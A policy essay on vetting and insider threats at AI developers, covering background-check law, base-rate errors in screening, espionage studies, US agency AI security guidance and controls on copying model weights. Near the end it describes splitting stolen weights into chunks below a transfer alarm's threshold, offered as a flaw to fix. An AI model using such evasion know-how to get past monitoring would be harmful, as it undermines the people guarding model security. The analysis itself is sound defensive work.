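Companies sometimes misread the export rules as a reason to discriminate. In 2019, Honda Aircraft agreed to pay $44,626 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had published at least 25 job advertisements requiring a particular citizenship status. The company had misunderstood the rules, which let permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum see controlled technology on the same terms as citizens, and so gave it no legal reason to turn them away.

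General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 after the Justice Department found that it had combined its export-control checks with its checks that staff were allowed to work in the US, and had required permanent residents to show foreign passports. The department advised employers to keep the two checks separate. It also sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, that year over the company's treatment of refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX denied discriminating, and the government dropped the case in 2025.

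### Consent to a background check

Under federal law, an employer that buys a background report from another company must first tell the applicant in writing and get written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy. California, where most leading developers have their headquarters, also requires employers to tell applicants more about any investigation into their character or way of life, and lets applicants request a copy of the report.

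These rights help people correct mistakes, but a spy could also use them to read the report and learn what had given him away. Just Security quotes Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, telling senators that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". His objection is reasonable when the candidate is a spy, but an innocent applicant who shares a spy's name would need to see the report to clear himself.

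A large developer can avoid some of these duties by using its own investigators. It can also ask for consent to further checks during employment, though it still has to obey employment and privacy law. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about the employee's access. Congress could also override the California disclosure rules for a few sensitive AI jobs. Either change would protect intelligence sources but make it harder for employees to find out why they lost access.

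### Pathogens and nuclear plants

The government already helps to decide which private employees may work with certain dangerous materials. For instance, laboratories that keep anthrax bacteria must get federal approval for each person with access to the bacteria. Nuclear power companies must investigate anyone who will enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort. Both systems cover Americans as well as foreigners.

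| | Dangerous pathogens | Nuclear power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Bioterrorism law of 2002 | Atomic Energy Act and federal regulations |
| Who is checked | People with access to listed pathogens and toxins | People with unescorted access to protected areas |
| Who decides | Health or agriculture officials, after an FBI assessment | The plant's operator, using FBI criminal records and its own investigation |
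| Standard | Listed reasons for refusal | Whether the person is trustworthy and reliable |
| Repeated | At least every three years | Record checks every three or five years, with continued observation at work |
| Challenge | Appeal to the department | Review within the company by someone independent |

In the pathogen system, a laboratory worker gives the FBI his fingerprints and personal details. The FBI compares them with criminal, immigration and other government databases. A conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, for example, bars him automatically. Citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, which include Iran but not China, are also barred unless they are permanent residents. The laboratory learns whether the worker is allowed access, but it doesn't receive the FBI's file.

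The 2002 law also lets officials deny access to someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power. This is the closest precedent for AI developers, because it lets officials use secret intelligence in deciding whether a private employee can access unclassified material. If an employee appeals, officials may consider evidence that the employee can't see when this is necessary to protect national security.

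At nuclear plants, the employer does more of the checking. The operator confirms the person's identity, looks into their past jobs, credit history and reputation, and arranges a psychological assessment. It also gets their criminal record from the FBI, and they can correct mistakes in it before the operator makes a final decision. Afterwards, supervisors must watch for worrying changes in behaviour. These checks are good for finding violent or unreliable workers, but they don't normally give the operator access to intelligence about foreign spies.

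### What a similar system for AI would need

The best starting point would be a statute that authorises the FBI to search its records on behalf of AI developers and requires companies to act on the results. A requirement with a clear legal basis would also allow companies to use the national security exception in Title VII. The president could create some security requirements by executive order, but only Congress could settle all these questions together.

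Officials would then need a list of sensitive posts. Pathogens and reactors are kept in specific places, but an AI developer's secrets are spread across servers, documents and people's heads. Just Security proposes three levels of checking. Most staff would be checked only for immigration status and against sanctions lists. People who use unreleased models or test models for weapons and hacking capabilities would be asked about their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a security clearance investigation.

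That seems a sensible way to keep the most intrusive checks rare. But Ding took documents about chips and networking, not model weights, so he might have escaped the strictest checks. The list should also include people who can collect a large part of the company's hardware designs or training methods. It should not include everyone who knows one useful trick, because that would cover most of the research staff.

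The third requirement is a standard for refusal. The military export rules offer a better model than nationality alone, which would be easy to apply but would treat Chen the same as a trained spy with the same passport. Under those rules, certain foreign companies can screen their employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, business ties or continuing contact with officials. These signs still need judgement, because a researcher who travels to China every year may be visiting her parents in Shanghai or reporting to a Chinese intelligence officer.

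Finally, an employee should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision and can examine the secret evidence. The employee should receive as full a summary of that evidence as secrecy allows. The ordinary clearance system is a poor model, because the Supreme Court decided in 1988 that a government employment board could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and judges have since been very reluctant to do so. Private employees never agreed to work with government secrets, so they have a stronger claim to an outside review. During the appeal, the company could move the employee to less sensitive work on full pay.

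### What officials and lawmakers have proposed

No proposal made public in 2025 or 2026 appears to contain all four parts. NSPM-11 comes closest to offering AI developers government vetting, but its only words on the subject are "assisting with personnel vetting". The agencies don't appear to have explained which staff they would check, what records they would use or how someone could appeal.

According to Just Security, citing The Information, members of the administration discussed barring foreign employees of American developers from the most advanced models. Industry objected, and the idea did not appear in Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and security.

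In January 2026, eleven US senators asked the Energy Department to ban Chinese citizens from its national laboratories, where much of the research is unclassified. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports that about 3,200 had received permission to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year, more than the senators thought the department could vet. The senators also argued that even a careful background check would not be enough, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help their country's intelligence services. Two of them, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, have introduced the GATE Act to limit access by citizens of adversary countries, according to *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026).

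The GATE Act concerns government laboratories and would not apply to AI developers, but the argument behind it would apply to them, because Chen has the same legal duties to China wherever she works. The argument is strongest for people whose families in China could suffer if they refused to help. It doesn't show that most of these people would be asked to help, or that an individual check could never distinguish between them.

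Section 606 of the intelligence bill before the U.S. Congress would set up a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department. The Director of National Intelligence would have to seek an agreement with the Commerce Secretary and try to open the office by 1 January 2028. The office's director would advise the Secretary, get intelligence about foreign spying to the right officials and help the department improve its own defences. The office's listed duties don't include vetting private companies' staff. It could still affect Chen, because Commerce decides on deemed-export licences, and better intelligence might help officials tell a risky applicant from a harmless one.

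The Senate committee's instructions to the FBI may matter more to employers. In the report on its bill, the committee directed the bureau's counterintelligence division and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to develop a joint strategy for giving AI companies threat intelligence and "defensive briefings". In a briefing, FBI agents could warn a developer about a fake recruiter, or about an employee whom a foreign service was trying to recruit. The developer would still have to decide what to do about the employee under ordinary employment law.

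## Would more vetting stop spies, and what would it cost?

More vetting would probably catch some insiders at AI developers. Because recruited insiders seem to be rare, it would also cast suspicion on many more innocent people than insiders. It would miss anyone who turned against the company after the check. Whether the gain outweighs the harm depends largely on what happens to the people who fail.

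### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 employees, and foreign intelligence services have recruited five of them. The developer introduces a check that flags 80 per cent of recruited employees and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. On average, it flags four of the five recruited employees and about 100 of the 4,995 loyal ones, so only about 4 per cent of the people it flags have been recruited.

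All these numbers are assumptions. Nobody knows how many insiders the developers employ, and nobody appears to have published error rates for vetting AI staff. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes both the number of people and the share of insiders.

| What changes | Insiders flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
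| Nothing | 4 of 5 | 100 | 4% |
| There are 50 insiders | 40 of 50 | 99 | 29% |
| The check wrongly flags 10% | 4 of 5 | 500 | 0.8% |
| The check wrongly flags 0.1% | 4 of 5 | 5 | 44% |
| The company checks only 200 people, 2 of them insiders | 1.6 of 2, on average | 4 | 29% |

Catching all five insiders would raise the share of flagged people who are guilty to only about 5 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters much more. If the company had no insiders, the check would still flag 100 people, and a nervous company might take that number as proof of a serious problem.

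The last row supports checking only people in sensitive posts, though it assumes that spies concentrate there. A second check also helps. If the company checked the 104 flagged employees again with an equally good test, about three insiders and two innocent people would fail both. But this works only if the two checks make independent mistakes, and an innocent engineer who often travels to China might fail both for the same reason.

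### The polygraph calculation

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, did a similar calculation for polygraph testing at the Energy Department's laboratories in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The committee imagined 10,000 employees including 10 spies, the same one in a thousand as in the example above, and assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supported.

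If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, so only about 0.5 per cent of those who failed would be spies. If they set a higher threshold for failing someone, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The AI developer's imaginary check is far better than this polygraph, which wrongly flags about 16 per cent of loyal staff to catch the same 80 per cent of spies.

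The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. It thought screening might still deter some spies or prompt confessions, but that a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not to action against the employee. In October 2006 the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen people unless it had a specific reason to test them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

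The committee noted some evidence that truthful people can react to the test as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. This matters especially for foreign staff. A truthful Chinese engineer who knows that officials distrust Chinese engineers might fail because of that distrust.

Psychological tests have similar problems. The Defense Department asked its personnel security research centre whether it should test more or all applicants. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research and interviewed nine experts for *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*. They found some personality traits are associated with a higher risk of insider attacks, but traits such as introversion are so common that screening for them would produce many false alarms. Applicants also lie, and one method that avoids relying on their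 answers is to have a clinician interview and score them, but this takes at least three hours per person, or 15,000 hours for 5,000 employees. Baweja and colleagues advised starting with the most sensitive posts and testing people again when colleagues or supervisors report concerns.

### What convicted spies had in common

The same research centre published two studies of known cases, based on public records. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of crimes that involved taking Defense Department material without permission. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examined 209 American citizens who committed espionage-related offences.

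| | Jaros and colleagues (83 people) | Herbig (209 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance when they began | 53 yes, 17 no, 13 unknown | 138 yes, 62 no, 9 unknown |
| Origin | 40 native-born, 17 naturalised, 26 unknown | All citizens, by design |
| How they started | 47 volunteered; 24 responded to a recruiter (some did both) | 120 volunteered; 87 responded to a recruiter; 2 unknown |

Only nine of the 83 people in the first study seem to have sought a job in order to steal. Jaros and colleagues found no evidence that the other 74 had such a plan. Stricter vetting at hiring would probably have stopped few of them, unless it could predict who would later decide to steal.

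Clearances may be useful even though most of the spies in both studies had them. People with clearances have more secrets to sell, and vetting may have kept out or deterred other would-be spies, who would appear in neither study. Researchers could measure the effect of vetting by comparing how often vetted and unvetted people with similar access become spies, but apparently nobody has.

Neither study can show how dangerous foreign citizens are, because Herbig left them out and the Defense Department gives most of its sensitive jobs to Americans. Of the 57 people whose origin Jaros and colleagues could establish, 70 per cent were native-born, close to the 65 per cent that Secrecy News reported from Herbig's earlier study, from 2008. A search limited to immigrants would have missed most of them. But naturalised citizens make up less than a tenth of the American population, so they were over-represented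 among the spies, even if all 26 people of unknown origin were born in the United States. This could mean they pose a higher average risk, or that investigators watch them more closely.

The evidence on motives is also mixed. According to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, the 2008 study found that divided loyalty was the sole or main motive in about half of cases since 1990, usually among naturalised citizens. In her 2017 study, Herbig put divided loyalty at 22 per cent among people who began spying after 1990, behind money at 28 per cent. She may have counted motives differently, but the later figures make it harder to treat foreign ties as the main warning sign.

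Volunteers outnumbered recruits in both studies. Intelligence about foreign recruiters would do little to identify an employee who contacts an embassy himself. Of the 87 recruits in Herbig's study, 30 were recruited by a friend or relative, who is unlikely to be on a list of suspicious recruiters.

Most of these spies took government secrets, so the studies are an imperfect guide to AI developers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers about 1,100 malicious insiders of all kinds. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them, or 14 per cent. This suggests that most malicious insiders act without being recruited, though recruitment may be more common at companies that foreign states badly want to penetrate.

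### How investigators caught them

Twenty-eight of the 83 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues dealt with an undercover agent or informant. In 32 cases, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of these somebody reported it. Twenty-one people had talked about the theft to someone who wasn't involved, usually a friend or colleague. These counts suggest that colleagues often have a chance to notice, though they don't show what first led investigators to each person.

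Herbig's case histories show how varied the first clue can be. The FBI took an interest in Robert Hoffman, a retiring Navy submarine specialist, after he described a trip to Belarus on social media. An agent posing as a Russian then wrote to him, and within hours Hoffman agreed to help.

Screening did help expose Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He didn't pass a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led investigators to look into his travel and finances. They arrested him in November 1996. He had joined the CIA years before he began spying, so his case supports repeated checks more than strict vetting at hiring.

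Cuban intelligence trained Ana Montes, including with practice polygraphs, before she became a leading analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. She spied for Cuba for 17 years. A professional service can prepare its agents for a check it knows about, an advantage that an honest employee with an unusual life doesn't have.

### Checks at hiring and controls afterwards

Given these cases, an AI developer would probably gain more from monitoring, repeated checks and limits on access than from stricter vetting at hiring. Ding, for instance, began copying Google's files about three years after he joined.

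Monitoring also produces false alarms, and they add up because it runs all the time. If software wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of 5,000 employees each working day, that makes five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 a year. But these alarms are easier to resolve than a failed polygraph. If an engineer uploads a large file to a personal account, security staff can look at the file and ask the engineer's manager about it. The National Research Council noted that examiners have no more accurate test to give someone who fails a polygraph.

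Developers can afford the staff for more vetting. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that most counter-intelligence jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and about $500,000 a year, so a team of twenty would cost $4 million to $10 million a year in salaries. Damage to morale may be a bigger problem than the expense, since employees who feel watched may leave or stop reporting their own mistakes.

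Companies can limit access without accusing anyone. A rule that two people must approve any copy of the model weights, for example, applies equally to citizens and foreigners, and it works whether a spy volunteered or was recruited. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI, 2013) recommended that companies give employees only the access they need, monitor intellectual property that leaves the network, and have a set procedure for departing staff.

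However, ten people in the study by Jaros and colleagues memorised the information instead of physically removing it. A researcher can remember how to train a large model, though nobody could memorise its weights.

### How much American AI depends on foreign researchers

The drawbacks of screening by nationality depend partly on how many researchers it would affect. About 70 per cent of leading researchers came from or studied in another country, according to an estimate in Just Security. *AI Talent Concentration*, a secondary source whose figures seem to date from 2022, reports that 38 per cent of top researchers in the United States are Chinese and 37 per cent are American. Such figures often use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

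Many people training for AI work also come from abroad. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers 2026) reports that international students earned more than half of AI-related master's degrees.

Most established Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left for Chinese employers. The sample is small and includes only people who had already succeeded in the United States, so it doesn't show how many students chose never to come. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, found that between 2019 and 2022 the United States became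 less attractive to top AI researchers and China became more attractive.

### What the China Initiative did to scientists

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is a warning about focusing on one country. Its stated target was economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but prosecutors also charged university scientists with hiding Chinese jobs or money from the agencies that funded them, which can be a crime but isn't spying. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. When the department ended the programme, Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had found no racial bias in the cases, but that grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

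*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) combines a survey of about 1,300 American university faculty of Chinese origin, carried out in the winter before the programme ended, with data on where scientists worked. In the survey, 72 per cent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. Junior faculty and grant holders were especially likely to consider leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more willing to answer, and a single survey can't show how the same people felt before 2018. The pandemic and worsening relations with China probably also affected the answers, but the survey is good evidence that fear was widespread among the scientists who replied.

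The evidence on departures is weaker. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) describes 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. Nearly half had seven years of faculty experience or less, which the paper treats as a sign that tensions had driven out older colleagues. But the paper reports that the group grew by an average of about 10 per cent a year. At that rate a group doubles in about seven years, so about half its members would have joined in that time even if nobody had left. The paper also cites a finding that departures of scientists of Chinese descent had been accelerating since 2010, eight years before the initiative.

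Sheehan and Zhuang's figures cover most of the same period and suggest that few leading AI researchers left because of such fears. Engineers at private companies don't need federal grants, so the programme may have been less threatening to them. None of these studies measures how many thefts the initiative prevented, so they can't show whether its benefits outweighed the harm.

### Is present screening too weak?

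Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a group that wants more public control over AI. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, she argues that technology companies operate under far fewer federal safeguards than other industries, and that foreign spies can benefit from learning a company's plans and partners even if they don't steal a model. Some Trump administration officials go further and call employing Chinese nationals a vulnerability in itself, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Randy Watt, a security consultant, says in the same article that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," which may be right, but he gives no data.

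Supporters of stricter screening can reasonably argue that investigating everyone flagged is worth the money, even though most are innocent. If a careful follow-up investigation costs $20,000 per person, investigating all 104 flagged employees would cost about $2 million, much less than training a leading model, and would give the company a chance to find the four spies among them. The company therefore has good reason to look more closely at a flagged employee who could copy the weights, but a 4 per cent chance of guilt is a very poor reason to dismiss him.

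Critics reply that even an investigation can do lasting harm. An employee who loses access for three months may miss a project that would have advanced his career, and his colleagues may keep avoiding him after he is cleared. Foreign staff would suffer most of this harm if investigators treated foreign ties as suspicious. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, citing a Financial Times report from June 2024, mentions concerns about growing xenophobia as Google, OpenAI and others tightened their checks.

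Nationality alone is a poor check. Suppose 1,000 of the developer's 5,000 employees are Chinese citizens, and four of the five insiders are among them. A Chinese employee would then be 16 times as likely to be an insider as anyone else. But if the company excluded all 1,000, it would lose 996 loyal employees to remove four insiders, and the fifth would remain. The foreign intelligence service could also recruit more insiders from the other 4,000.

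Supporters of nationality limits can answer that the company could keep the 1,000 people away from the model weights and let them do other work instead of dismissing them. They also argue that character is irrelevant if Chinese officials can threaten an honest engineer's parents. The fact that 87 out of 100 researchers stayed in the United States also doesn't show that none of them passed on secrets.

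The danger of threats to relatives is a reason to ask who has close family within a hostile government's reach, but nationality is a poor guide to that. An American citizen may have parents in Beijing, while a Chinese citizen's whole family may live in California.

Restrictions on Chinese staff could also help China. Simon (2026) argues that American science has gained by attracting Chinese students and keeping many of them during their most productive years. According to ITIF, every Chinese-born AI researcher who works in the United States is one fewer for China. A researcher barred from the most interesting work might legally take his knowledge to a Chinese competitor.

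Developers could narrow this disagreement by recording how many employees their checks flag, how many of those turn out to be innocent, and whether the checks wrongly flag some nationalities more often than others. They could give the totals to an outside reviewer without naming anyone. No developer appears to have published such figures.

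## What security guidance has the government written for AI developers?

Even a thorough background check can't show who will turn against a company later, so an AI developer also needs procedures that limit what any one person can do. US agencies have published a lot of advice on securing AI since 2023, but most of it is for organisations that use AI, and little is for the few companies that train the most capable models. In December 2025 Congress ordered the NSA to write guidance on preventing theft by hostile states. The NSA does not appear to have published any yet.

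### Advice and binding rules

Procedural guidance describes how to do security work, such as who should approve a request, what to record and how often to check. For example, an agency might advise a company to review each month who can open its model files, and to remove access for anyone who has changed jobs. The company can ignore this advice without risking a fine, but a binding rule in a law, regulation or contract can be enforced.

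Voluntary guidance can become mandatory, as NIST's security requirements did for defence contractors. Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 orders the defence department to adopt a security policy for all the AI it uses, covering risks such as unauthorised access and tampering with training data, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department's next contracts with AI developers may therefore require steps that are now only recommended. Voluntary guidance could also matter in a lawsuit, because a customer harmed by a theft could ask why the company had skipped a step that the NSA recommended.

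### What the agencies have published

*Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in November 2023, was the first major joint document. According to the NSA, it wrote the guidelines with CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other partners for developers, providers and owners of AI systems. Their advice to developers is to work out who might attack the system, keep track of models and data, and protect the model from being copied directly or reconstructed through queries. The guidelines apply both to companies that train leading models and to businesses that build customer-service programs on another company's model. They contain little advice on how to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

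In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center issued its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The NSA intended it for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors that run AI "designed and developed by an external entity", according to CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. Even so, its advice on model weights is more specific than that in the 2023 guidelines. The NSA recommends keeping the weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network and limiting the ways other software can reach them. A contractor that runs a model on its own computers has a copy that could be stolen, so it needs some of the same protection as the developer.

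In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on securing the data used in AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). It covered three dangers: bad data from suppliers, deliberate tampering, and drift, in which the data a system handles in use gradually becomes less like its training data. ExecutiveGov lists some of the remedies, including digital signatures, which reveal whether someone has altered a file, and records of where data came from. The guidance was mainly for organisations that use AI. A developer could use it against sabotage, but it would do little against theft, because signing a file doesn't stop anyone from copying it.

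In March 2026 the NSA issued guidance on the AI supply chain with seven foreign partners. The guidance is for organisations that develop, deploy or buy AI, and covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. The agencies want buyers to ask their suppliers about the listed risks, so leading developers will often be answering these questions.

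In April 2026, the agencies' next joint document warned that a single break-in can do much more damage if an AI agent has more permissions than it needs. It advised introducing agents gradually and keeping people in charge of them. The agencies wrote this advice for organisations that use agents (NSA, 2026). Developers use them too, often to write and run the software that trains their models, where excess permissions are more dangerous. In October the agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which agents act outside their users' intentions, particularly during testing (NSA, 2026). Those practices suit companies that train models, but they are not mainly about spies.

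The September 2026 advisory on distillation is the clearest exception, because in it the agencies made three requests directly to American AI companies. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds that the agencies matched the Chinese companies' methods to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so security teams can look up defences more easily. But the advisory covers only distillation, and there are other ways to take a model's abilities.

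In July 2024, NIST also published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which covers companies that produce models, build on them, or buy them. NIST recommends protecting model weights in proportion to the risk, for instance with encryption, approval by several people, or computers with no connection to other networks. In August 2025, it announced a plan to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to five situations, four that involve using or adapting AI and one that involves developing it.

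The agencies understandably focus on users, since there are thousands of them and only a handful of leading developers, but advice on deployment may come too late to protect a developer's most valuable models. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, argues that the real danger is the theft of models that companies are still developing and testing internally. The column probably underrates the theft of released models, whose weights are usually secret too, but it is right that a model needs protection from the start of training.

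### Section 6601

Section 6601 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the AI Security Center to develop guidance to defend AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025). This adds to the two specific functions the centre had under the previous year's law, which were to write guidance against techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information about them, and to promote secure use of AI in national security systems and by defence contractors (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*).

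The NSA director must identify three things for this guidance:

1. Weaknesses in advanced AI, with a focus on hacking and on the particular difficulties of protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.
2. Parts of the supply chain, or of the process of developing a model, that would help a hostile state improve its own AI or compromise American systems.
3. Strategies for identifying, protecting against, detecting, responding to and recovering from hacking by hostile states.

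The second item could be the most useful to a developer. No company can protect everything to the highest standard, and a developer can only guess which of its secrets a Chinese competitor still lacks. American intelligence agencies may know. If Chinese engineers have already worked out a training method, money spent guarding it is wasted, and the NSA could advise the developer to protect something else. The third item is more conventional, since NIST has long organised its general cybersecurity advice around the same five tasks.

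The director may work with other agencies, researchers and companies on the guidance and may give them computing resources, but none of them has to cooperate. Unlike the intelligence-sharing pilot in section 701 of the Senate's 2027 bill, section 6601 doesn't require a company to have a government customer, so Anthropic could take part. But it also lacks section 701's ban on favouritism, and the director decides who receives the guidance.

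He must publish the guidance but may classify it, so he could comply with the law by issuing a secret document that only a few companies read. He may also update the guidance from time to time.

Section 6601 sets no deadline, so the NSA isn't late. The omission was probably deliberate, because U.S. Congress (2025) set deadlines in several nearby sections of the same act, such as 60 days for a strategy on sharing intelligence about emerging technologies and 240 days for a report on nuclear power at intelligence sites.

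Almost a year later, the guidance that Congress ordered doesn't seem to be public. The NSA's public library lists fifteen documents dated between 22 July and 23 November 2026. The closest match is the distillation advisory, which doesn't cover break-ins or the supply chain. The NSA restricts access to some of its guidance, so selected companies may have a version that isn't public.

From December 2027, the NSA director may close the AI Security Center if he explains his reasons to the congressional intelligence committees at least six months beforehand. Congress made writing the guidance one of the center's functions, so it isn't clear whether the NSA would still have to write it after the center closed.

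### What Congress left out

Members of both houses had proposed more demanding versions in 2025. In June, Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which called for an "AI Security Playbook". Senator Todd Young wrote a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). Some of section 6601's wording is very close to that of these bills.

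| | House bill | Senate bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced attackers | The same | Hostile states |
| Model weights | In the definition of theft and in a study | Procedures to protect them | Not mentioned |
| Insiders and vetting | In a study of a government-run project | Procedures to reduce the threat | Not mentioned |
| Heavy government involvement | Study required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
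| Work with developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Unclassified version | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |

The most unusual part of the House bill is the study it would have required from the NSA. The agency would have had to identify which levels of security, if any, would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI. It would also have described a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment, including how officials would vet staff, decide on security clearances and catch spies.

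LaHood and his colleagues added that the request to identify those levels did not authorise or require any regulation, apparently because they expected that some developers might see the study as the first step towards a government takeover. RAND's researchers thought that companies could not reach the highest of their five security levels without government help. An official answer would still be useful, because it would tell developers which protections they can build now and which they would have to wait for.

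Young's bill doesn't include this study, which would have been more useful to a company's security chief. The NSA would have had to recommend procedures for protecting model weights, controlling access to networks, countering spies and reducing insider threats, "including personnel vetting processes". It would also have prepared classified material for briefing companies.

The worst omission was probably insiders, because the best-documented cases at American AI developers involve employees. Section 6601 does not stop the NSA from covering vetting, and an engineer who sells a training method gives a hostile state access to the development process, which falls under the second item. But the NSA specializes in signals and computers, and may well concentrate on hacking if the law mentions little else. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in August 2026 that it had "repeatedly heard" of a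 gap in engaging AI companies about foreign spying.

The lack of deadlines also makes it harder for Congress to notice a delay. If section 6601 had included the House bill's timetable, the NSA would have had to give the intelligence committees a final report by 14 September 2026.

Both bills also defined the technology they covered as advanced AI that would pose a grave threat to national security if stolen. Section 6601 has no such definition, so the NSA could write another guide for everyone who uses AI. The bills' narrower definition would be better because it fits the models that hostile states most want to steal.

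### A test-bed at the NSA

Under Section 704 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027, the AI Security Center would run a research test-bed to learn from experiments. Companies and academics could use this secure computing environment to study AI security at a subsidised price. If a developer agreed, these users could also test its private models there, including before release.

The researchers could publish their results, except where this would reveal classified information or the developer's secrets. In return for taking part, developers would get guidance based on the tests about threats to their models and ways foreign states could use the models for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. Developers would not have to follow it.

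Suppose researchers found that a certain pattern of questions made an unreleased model reveal its hidden reasoning, which distillers value. The NSA could warn the developer before any distiller had access to the model. That warning would be much more specific than the agencies' published advice. However, if testing required a copy of the weights, there would be one more copy that could be stolen, on someone else's computers. The developer could reduce this risk by letting the researchers question the model remotely, but then they could not examine how it works internally.

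The Senate Intelligence Committee proposed almost the same test-bed in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), but Congress dropped it from the law that established the centre. The new version still directs the NSA to use resources provided under a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The drafting also clashes with section 6601, though this would be easy to correct. The committee would insert the test-bed as paragraph 3 of the centre's functions, where the theft guidance now stands, so the instructions for writing the guidance would refer to the test-bed instead.

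The committee approved the whole bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill has not become law.

### Who may copy the model weights?

Almost every guide advises companies to give people only the access they need. To apply this to model weights, a developer first has to find every copy. Copies may be on the computers that train the model, on test machines, in backups and on the servers that run it for customers. Strict limits on the main copy won't protect the weights if two hundred people can open an old backup.

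SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls. A company must adapt the controls to its own circumstances, sometimes by filling in a blank such as a time limit. The table shows how an imaginary developer with a two-terabyte model might apply four of them.

| General control | The developer's rule |
|---|---|
| Give people the least access their work needs | Researchers question the model through an interface; only twelve engineers can read the files |
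| Require two people to approve certain actions | An engineer and a security officer must approve any copy leaving the secure store, and the approval expires after four hours |
| Review the records of what people did | A team that can't copy the weights checks the records daily; any transfer above 20 gigabytes sets off an alarm |
| Remove access when someone leaves | The engineer loses access within an hour of resigning |

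These rules are concrete but contain mistakes. For example, a thief who knows about the alarm could send the model out in 106 pieces of 19 gigabytes each. The alarm should also count the total data an account has sent over several weeks.

Automatic copying is a harder problem. A developer with millions of customers runs its model on thousands of machines, and software copies the weights to them whenever demand rises. Two people can't approve every copy, but they could approve the program once and allow it to send encrypted weights only to machines on an approved list. Anyone who can change the list can send the weights somewhere else, so changes to it also need two approvals. Switching off the approval system needs two approvals as well, so that an administrator can't do it alone.

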